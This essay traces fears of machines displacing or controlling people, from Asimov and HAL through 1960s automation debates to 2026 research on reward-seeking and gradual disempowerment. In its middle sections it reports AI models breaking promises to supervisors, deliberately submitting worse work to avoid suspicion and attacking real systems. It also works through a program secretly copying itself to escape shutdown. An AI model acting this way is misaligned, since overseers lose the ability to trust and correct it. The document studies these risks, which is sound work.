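Asimov got most of his plots from the laws going wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their sun shielding working. They give the order casually, so the Second Law affects Speedy only weakly. The Third Law affects it more than usual, because Speedy was expensive and the manufacturer had strengthened that law. There is danger near the selenium pool, and at a certain distance from it the two laws exactly balance, so Speedy runs in circles there for hours. The First Law doesn't help, because Speedy does not know that the men will die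 without the selenium. One of them finally walks out into the heat so that the robot can see a person in danger.

The plot of *The Naked Sun* (1957) depends on the First Law preventing only the harm a robot knows about. One robot can poison a drink and another can serve it without either knowingly hurting anyone. The villain plans warships with robot brains that will assume enemy ships carry no crew. Claude models were in much the same position in 2026, when they attacked real computer systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

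"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the most relevant of these stories because it describes a takeover. Four great Machines manage the world's economy. They extend the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and conclude that humanity would suffer if anyone dismantled them. So they arrange small errors in production that make their opponents lose their jobs. Nobody dies, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin approves, but another character observes that mankind has lost its say in its own future. The Machines take charge because they obey a law that Asimov had devised to make robots safe, without any ambition or hatred.

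### Harm without malice

Clarke also wrote about a machine that kills without hatred. In his novel *2001* (1968), the mission's planners order HAL, the ship's computer, to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, although its designers built it to report the truth. HAL starts making mistakes, and the astronauts decide to disconnect it. HAL regards disconnection as death, so it sets out to kill them "without rancor—but without pity" and complete the mission alone.

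HAL's reasoning is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would have some of the same reasons for action. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that, unless its designers prevent it, almost any system that pursues goals will try to protect itself, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing its goals. Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine cooperative, as Clarke had assumed it would.

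Suppose a program has to transcribe as many old parish registers as it can in a year, and manages one a day. There is an even chance that its owners will switch it off after 100 days to save money. If it starts transcribing right away, it can expect to finish about 232 registers, the average of 100 and 365. If it first spends five days copying itself onto a computer that its owners don't know about, it will finish 360 whatever they decide. Spending another ten days acquiring a second computer would raise the total to 700.

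This calculation does not include freedom or survival. The figures would be the same for a program that translated one poem a day, so both programs would have a reason to copy themselves and look for more computers, although their goals are unrelated.

Supervision changes the result. Suppose that if the owners catch the program copying itself, they switch it off at once and it finishes nothing. Copying then helps it, on average, only if the chance of getting caught is below about 35 per cent. A program that calculated this way would behave well only under good supervision, so its record in a closely watched laboratory would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

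One objection to the claim about "almost any goal" is that engineers do not choose goals at random. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim. In a simple case, a machine can end up in one of four situations, one of which is being switched off, while the other three require it to keep running. If someone ranks the four at random, the favourite will require a running machine three times out of four. With a hundred situations, of which one is being switched off, the figure is 99 times out of a hundred. But engineers can look for the rare goal that makes a machine indifferent to being switched off, though nobody has yet shown how to give such a goal reliably to a very capable system.

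The argument also depends on the size of the job. A program that has to transcribe one register by this evening has almost no use for a second computer, and most requests to current AI systems are similarly small. The argument applies better to agents that work for weeks on one project, and companies are now trying to build such agents.

McCarthy would probably have pointed to his constraints. If the owners forbid the program to use any computer but its own, and the program cannot break the rule, it can no longer copy itself. This works well when a programmer writes the rule into the code, but trained models sometimes break the rules they are given, as they did in Kouremetis's tests.

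A sceptic can also point out that most people with long-range goals don't seize power. A woman who wants to open a bakery could use more money, but she doesn't rob a bank to get it. She has a conscience, though, and the police are stronger than she is. A machine might have no conscience and might one day be harder to stop. Omohundro and Bostrom identified a reason many machines would have to resist control, but neither measured how often a machine would act on it.

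### McCarthy's reward button

In his letter, McCarthy made an exception to his own argument for systems that improve themselves in ways no human understands, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, might do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He considered the 1972 attempts at such systems too primitive to be dangerous. He wanted people to understand intelligence first and then write programs based on that understanding.

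Nobody in this example deliberately programs a desire for power. The designer gives the machine a harmless goal, and controlling the designer turns out to be a good way to reach it. McCarthy described a case of instrumental convergence 36 years before Omohundro's paper.

Reinforcement learning is much closer to the approach he distrusted than to the one he recommended. The reward button is now usually a test or model that scores the work. Models trained this way may learn to do the job, or they may learn to get high scores instead.

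High rates of cheating do not answer this objection. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning a high score by doing something the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which requires the model to reason about what will score well and act on it. A well-known program for a boat-racing game reward-hacked by spinning in circles to earn points, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model is reward-seeking if it notices that it could fake its test results but does the job properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it, even though its behaviour is exactly what the designers wanted.

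### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, training manuals and a company meeting transcript, which treated the new belief as ordinary fact. A capable model might have suspected a test if they had simply stated the belief in the prompt. The documents described what the grader liked but not how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy.

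One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The tests used Python, which treats both the same. If the first copy used single marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might use single marks on the assumption that users like them too.

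The researchers checked the method on three models: one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified all three correctly on short programming tasks. On three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers blamed weak training, and noted that the original model already leaned that way. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and changes in the gap during training are better evidence.

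They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training continued, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the grader's rivals against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little.

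Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other taught the opposite. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

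| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Late version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned anything from the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. In one run, which the researchers singled out as striking, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." A second test, in which the model had a motive to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

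A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in one based on Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model much more responsive to its grader, though the effect varied widely between the two.

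These versions of o3 were research snapshots, so the results do not show how the product that OpenAI released would behave. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger called vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer had published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it, but this result makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

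### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical theory of the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against several training set-ups and models. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes this more likely.

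Simple arithmetic shows why that is plausible. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, split equally among different kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, training can reinforce a trick that works on only one of them up to 1,000 times. If there are 1,000 kinds, it can reinforce the trick at most ten times. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, so training can reinforce that habit up to 10,000 times in either case. In the essay's toy model, this reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

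But doing what the user wants also works on nearly every kind of task, so variety alone does not favour pleasing the grader over serving the user. The two strategies earn different scores only when the grader makes a mistake, and then the reward-seeking model does better. Developers could therefore weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking by building more accurate graders, although this gets harder as models take on work that people struggle to check.

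### From pleasing a grader to controlling it

A model that breaks a promise to pass a test has not tried to govern anyone. The late version of o3 pursued a good score on the task in front of it, and the experiments give no sign that it was planning for anything later. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut its promise-breaking to 9 per cent, so whoever sets the grading has a good deal of power over it. A change in grading would not remove a person's ambition to rule.

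This kind of control lasts only while a model expects someone to grade it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that treat approval as an end in itself from models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later. They cannot tell the two apart with their method, because both kinds please the grader as long as grading continues. A model with another purpose would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect it. They also mention the possibility, raised by McCarthy, that a reward-seeking model might try to seize the reward process itself.

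Some models have already deceived their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers also cannot rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that it was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

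Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but argues, in an analysis it calls speculative, that motives centred on doing well in training and tests could lead to people losing power. Fooling a faulty test was far easier for the models in these experiments than controlling the people who had written it. A more capable model might find it easier to control those people, as McCarthy feared, without its makers having programmed any wish to rule.

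## The objection that people will still be needed and in charge

Because machines could push people aside without wanting to, many who dismissed the fear of replacement in the 1960s relied more on economics and politics than on the machines' lack of ambition. They expected that employers would always have some use for people, and that people would go on giving the orders. Either expectation could fail while the other held. Employers in 1900 needed cart-horses, for example, but the horses had no control over the work. A retired shareholder can still vote in a company that doesn't need her work.

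### The automation debate of the 1960s

American unemployment was about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War. It then rose gradually, and it stayed above 5 per cent in the early 1960s, as firms were installing their first computers. On 22 March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that blamed machines for the unemployment. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, described three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. It expected cybernation to bring "almost unlimited productive capacity" and to require less and less human labour.

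The committee reported that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, and that a durable machine might cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Officially, four million people were out of work, but the committee put the number who wanted jobs at over eight million, because the statistics left out people who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

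The committee's main worry was income. Most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, so people who lost their jobs to machines would be unable to buy what the machines made. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. It did not fear a takeover by machines. It wanted elected governments to plan and even encourage the spread of cybernation, and assumed that they could. The economist Robert Heilbroner warned in 1965 that human labour itself might gradually become redundant, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts.

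Many economists thought this fear confused jobs with work. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* describes the supposed mistake. When a new machine lets a man make twice as many widgets an hour, people conclude that the factory needs half as many hours of labor, but that follows only if customers never buy more of anything.

The White House's reply, which the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution printed with its memorandum, mentioned a planned commission. That August, Congress set one up, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members came mostly from business, unions and universities. One of them, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates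 jobs, not work" and rejected the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid employment obsolete.

The commission argued mostly from arithmetic. If an hour of work yields 2.8 per cent more each year, the labour force grows by 1.9 per cent and average hours fall by 0.3 per cent, the economy has to grow by about 4.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 growth averaged only 2.4 per cent, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent, even though firms kept buying computers. Productivity growth had risen since the war from 2 per cent a year to 3.2, but outside farming only to 2.5. Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, had already complained in The New York Review of Books that the case for a revolution rested on speculation.

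The commission was right about the 1960s. Unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969, with some help from spending on the Vietnam War, and the United States now has more than twice as many people in work as it had in 1965. But Congress had asked about the next ten years, and the commission did not attempt to deal with the distant future. It showed that computers had not caused the unemployment of 1960, but it did not show that machines could never cause unemployment. The commission was also closer to the Triple Revolution committee than its tone suggests, since it too recommended a floor under family income, and wanted the government to act as employer of last resort.

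### What happened to the horses

Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist, reviewed the commission's work in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He liked many of its recommendations but thought it had avoided the main question. He illustrated this with a fable about a National (Horse) Commission that meets in 1907.

By 1907, the number of horses had risen for as long as anyone had counted them, the output of oats per horse was growing, and farm horses worked fewer hours a year than in 1890. The horse commission would have projected these trends forward. Then cars, lorries and tractors arrived. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, put the number of American horses and mules at more than 21 million in 1900 and three million in 1960. Race tracks employed more horses than ever, but far too few to make up for the lost farm work. Measured productivity per remaining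 farm horse would have soared. Leontief thought that no amount of government spending could have saved the displaced horses.

Leontief did not predict that people would lose their jobs as horses had. He thought it could conceivably happen but people would never allow it because, unlike horses, they can vote. He also remarked that a horse that owned shares would have prospered even after every draught animal had lost its job. The question was therefore how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of the machines, whereas the commission had treated it as a question about total spending.

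Herbert Simon had used horses a year earlier to reach an optimistic conclusion. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, the book with his twenty-year forecast, he pointed out that a horse's existence depends on the market. When demand for horses fell, people bred fewer, whereas people do not disappear when demand for labour falls. This is an odd reason for optimism, because workers who stay in the market when fewer employers want them push wages down.

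### Simon's equation

Simon had a better argument than the one about breeding. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets it out. Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital to make more. Competition drives the price of the good down to what it costs to make:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *a* the hours of labour in one unit of the good, *b* the capital used up in making it, and *r* the rate of interest. Suppose that $100 worth of goods takes $40 of capital and four hours of work. At 5 per cent interest the capital costs $42, which leaves $58 for labour, or $14.50 an hour. If a new method needs only $30 of capital, the capital costs $31.50. That leaves $68.50 for the same four hours, and the wage rises to about $17.

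Inventions that save labour have the same effect. If the interest rate stays the same, investors get no more than before, and workers get the whole gain. Simon concluded that better technology could lower wages only by making capital so scarce that interest rates rose sharply.

That exception matters more than Simon allowed. Suppose somebody invents a way to make $100 of goods from $80 of capital and no labour. At 5 per cent interest this costs $84, so anyone who can borrow will build such machines, and their borrowing will raise interest to 25 per cent, where the method only breaks even. Saving more will not lower the rate, because the extra capital can always go into more machines. An employer who still uses the old method must now pay $50 for his $40 of capital, which leaves $50 for four hours of work. The hourly wage therefore falls to $12.50, and it keeps falling as the machines improve.

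| Capital needed to make $100 of goods without labour | Interest rate | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| No such method exists | 5 per cent | $14.50 |
| $80 | 25 per cent | $12.50 |
| $50 | 100 per cent | $5.00 |
| $40 | 150 per cent | nothing |

These interest rates are absurd because the model is so simple, but the direction is right. Simon's result holds as long as production needs some human labour, and people fear machines that remove that need. The result can also fail under less extreme assumptions. The economist Ben Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he and two colleagues had overturned it just by assuming that capital gets more expensive as firms demand more of it.

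Simon was not much interested in such a distant case. When Heilbroner mocked Simon's forecast of average incomes of $112,000 in 2046, Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he was preoccupied with his own generation and his children's. He said their problems would be poverty, population and the bomb, and that people should save their worry for those instead of using it up on the "bogeyman of automation."

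### Comparative advantage and the fifty-cent ceiling

Simon expected people to still have work, even though he wrote in 1960 that within twenty-five years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". Langlois (2002) explains why in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does well to hire him, because each hour she spends typing costs her an hour of legal fees. Although she is better at both jobs, he has a comparative advantage in typing, which means that he gives up less by doing it.

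Simon applied this to computers. If they are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will use them for the accounts, and will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. (It turned out the other way round. Stenography has almost vanished, while the United States still has well over a million bookkeeping clerks.)

The theory of comparative advantage explains who does which job, but not what the job pays. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and does as much in that hour as a person does in four. An employer can then get an hour's worth of human work for $0.50, so no employer will pay a person more than $0.50 an hour. That person may still have a comparative advantage, and even a job, but cannot live on the wage. In *R.U.R.*, cheap Robot labour ruins human workers in this way.

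Whether people will still be needed depends on why a machine-hour costs $2. If only a few machines exist, and other firms can earn $100 an hour by having them design medicines, nobody can rent one for less than that. If a machine can do four hours of a clerk's filing in one hour, an employer would save money by renting it only if clerks cost more than $25 an hour.

| Cost of a machine-hour | Reason for the cost | Most an employer will pay a person per hour |
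|---|---|---|
| $100 | Machines are scarce and have better uses | $25.00 |
| $20 | Factories have built many more | $5.00 |
| $2 | Anyone can have another for what it costs to make and run | $0.50 |

In every row the machine is four times as good as the person at filing. Comparative advantage protects her wage only to the extent that the machine is needed elsewhere. The writer Martin Ford illustrates this in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* with a farmer who owns oxen. If tractors were scarce, they would do the most valuable work and leave other work for the oxen. But the farmer can buy as many tractors as he has fields, and has to if his neighbours do. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979), Leontief thought that in many operations even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with very powerful machines, and that a general wage cut would only delay their adoption.

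David Ricardo introduced the theory of comparative advantage in 1817, applying it to trade between England and Portugal. Machines, unlike countries, can be manufactured. When Ricardo considered them, he came to think that they were "often very injurious to the interests of the class of laborers", as Leontief reminded his readers.

Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs a processor and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. So AI labor should remain scarce for a while, and its price should fall as more factories and power stations are built.

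The ceiling does not apply where customers want a person, as they usually do for a priest or a footballer, though the example of the race tracks suggests that this will provide few jobs. If machines make everything cheaper, $0.50 will also buy more than it does now. But food takes land and heating takes energy, and the owners of the machines will be bidding for both, which could keep food and heating expensive.

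Simon thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than brains. So far he has been right, and robots still struggle with tasks such as folding laundry. But he also saw that instead of building a machine that can cope with rough ground, people can flatten the ground, as the railway companies did when they laid track. Langlois expected that it would always make economic sense to build machines that do one thing superbly and leave judgement to people. Language models are evidence against this, since one model can keep accounts, draft contracts and write software.

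### What the job figures show so far

Employers have had capable language models for about four years, and economists disagree about their effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant change in either, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. But the records stopped in 2024, before agents could do much.

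The clearest signs of harm concern the young. At Stanford, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France similarly found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not noticeably dropped (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026).

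Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, perhaps a weak economy. AI's role in a larger American shortfall is also uncertain. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people firms never hired, and the researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

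Programming is a useful case because AI has changed it most. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it. When a machine speeds up one part of a job, the parts it can't do become the bottleneck, and people who can do them become more valuable. The commission's optimism rests on the same reasoning, which holds as long as the machine can't do those parts.

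So far the figures show displacement at the edges of the labour market, but nothing like what happened to the horses. The argument about wages concerns machines that do nearly everything, so these figures can't settle it. Falling pay across most occupations while output rose quickly would be a much worse sign, and none of these studies has found that.

### Partners for a time

People might remain in charge even if no employer needed them. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, gave the best-known account of how people and computers might share control. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. No other insect can pollinate the tree, and the insect's larva feeds in the fruit, so neither can live without the other. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would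 form a similar partnership in thinking.

J. C. R. Licklider had kept a record of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer in seconds. When he had to compare six experiments, he spent several hours converting the data because no two experimenters had used the same measure of speech-to-noise ratio. In his view, a computer could do all that work, while people would ask the questions, set the goals and judge the results.

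Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary, which later admirers often leave out. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. From that guess he allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also described systems that engineers had meant to be fully automatic, in which the remaining people were there more to help the machines than to be helped by them, doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

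Licklider's paper is poor support for the view that people will stay in charge. He explained why people would be useful partners while computers were bad at asking questions, but gave no reason why the partnership should continue once computers got better at it.

Alan Turing had been blunter nine years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk to The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and that they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. But he said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

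In his BBC talk that May, he considered that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not say who would decide when to do it. Even then, he said, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Being able to switch machines off gives people control only if they can manage without them. Butler had made much the same point about steam engines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Nobody had taken control of the computers, but the crash showed how much disruption a deliberate shutdown would cause. An owner who can switch off one misbehaving program still has a great deal of control, but a government that wanted to switch off every system of a kind its hospitals and banks relied on would need to have kept the old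 methods in use and retained the staff who knew them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people are in charge largely because they are needed, and would lose control if they were no longer needed. Their argument has six premises.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
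2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human workers and human thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Money, politics and culture affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
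6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even unable to keep themselves alive.

No machine in this story rebels or wants anything. The story also shows what Leontief's reassurance leaves out. He trusted voters not to let machines replace them as machines had replaced horses, but governments have respected voters partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If machines did all three, a government would not have to worry about a general strike.

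Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of whether governments will still serve people they don't need. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, and many such governments largely ignore them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive when a government needs its people's money less. Norway still depends on Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets, though, and no country has yet tested whether those institutions would survive if the government didn't need its people's work either.

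Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the most developed case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mainly dispute that AI will quickly take over human work and, with it, control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to use those products, which is slow. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to rebuild their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades too, which would give laws and habits time to adjust.

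They expect human work to shift towards control instead of disappearing. When industrial machines took over much manual labour, many people went on to operate and look after them. Similarly, they expect more and more of people's jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Engineers already know many ways to control a system without trusting its motives, such as auditing it, limiting its access and adding automatic cut-outs. Firms have a reason to use these methods, because a system that nobody can control is a bad product.

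There is evidence that people will still be needed and in charge. Cruise lost its permit to operate in California after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and General Motors later stopped paying for its robotaxis. Regulators still require two pilots in an airliner even though the autopilot does most of the flying. When one firm ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI, they did so without raising the share of changes that later had to be reversed, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026).

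Cruise's failure was visible, and everyone knew whose car it was. The losses that worry Kulveit and colleagues happen without such an event. If a bank lets a model decide on loans, and the model slowly comes to favour profitable customers over those in need, no accident reveals the change. Human supervisors also have to be worth their wages. A firm that pays people to check its models is slower than a rival that uses another model to do it, and if that second model costs $0.50 an hour, the ceiling on wages applies to supervisors too. Airlines still keep two pilots in the cockpit because the law requires it of every airline.

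The objection depends largely on whether governments will still require human supervision once it costs more than it is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about the next few years, because job figures have changed little. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a time when machines can also do the supervising, which slow adoption would only delay.

### The dispute of November 2026

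In November 2026 leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should stay in control of AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

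Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Axios stood by its report. Five days after the report appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

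In 1951 Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. The companies building them were now accusing one another, more or less openly, of being willing to let that happen. None of the three executives defended a handover, but each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring, and the employees Axios described apparently disagree with them.

Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear enough for a car, whose passenger chooses where to go, but less clear in a welfare office. A model that assesses one application for benefits is completing a task. If it assesses all of them, and officials overrule it once in a thousand cases because they have no time to read the rest, it is deciding who gets help, even though no minister proposed that it should.

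## The objection that it was too early to plan for

In 1972 no machine could assess an application for benefits, so no government had to decide how often officials should overrule one. Someone could accept the whole argument that machines would replace humanity and still see no point in planning for it yet. A group of mostly machine intelligence researchers came close to this position in Italy that June, after spending five days on the threats their work might pose to humanity.

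### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie needed almost two years of letters to persuade the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for the meeting and host it at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. In April 1971 he meant to discuss "possible threats to man", including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of their own intellect. He wanted the words "social responsibility" in the title. By June 1972 the title referred only to "social implications", and the agenda covered benefits as well as threats. Powell reconstructed this history from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers.

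The ten official participants were Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour came as "lay assessor" because he was personally interested in the subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also attended, but Olson counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussion omits her.

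According to that outline, the group feared that:

- people would lose freedom as decisions passed from them to machines;
- people would lose control of systems too complex for them to understand;
- automatic networks running cities would disregard human values;
- political megalomaniacs would use machine intelligence;
- democracies would turn tyrannical with better means of detection, persuasion and coercion;
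- countries would compete ruthlessly to build it.

None of this requires a machine that wants to rule. The group also considered remedies, such as government control of access to large databases and programs that could understand other programs. It could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

At the end, the members signed a joint conclusion. They agreed that computing and automation already had "increasingly important social consequences", but thought that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They recommended no action and did not commit themselves to further work.

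### The Lighthill report and the meetings that never took place

Michie had a pressing worry of his own that summer, because the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill was assessing British research on artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of it. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972 and the council published it in 1973. He wanted money moved from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. An introductory note to the *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in the field, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and the council.

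Powell thinks this threat may explain why Michie added benefits to the agenda. She also calls the group's claim that it was too early to speculate disingenuous, since its members speculated freely about risks and then put off doing anything about them. She is right that they speculated, but it can be honest to predict a problem and put off acting on it, as when a doctor tells a patient he may need a new hip in twenty years but declines to operate now. The evidence about funding also mostly concerns Michie, the member keenest to carry on.

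Michie asked for £4,000 to run a two-year study with the same group. Balfour told him there "seemed rather little support" for it among the others. Michie then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By then he had accepted Olson's point, and he invited an Oxford historian, Michael Hurst, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

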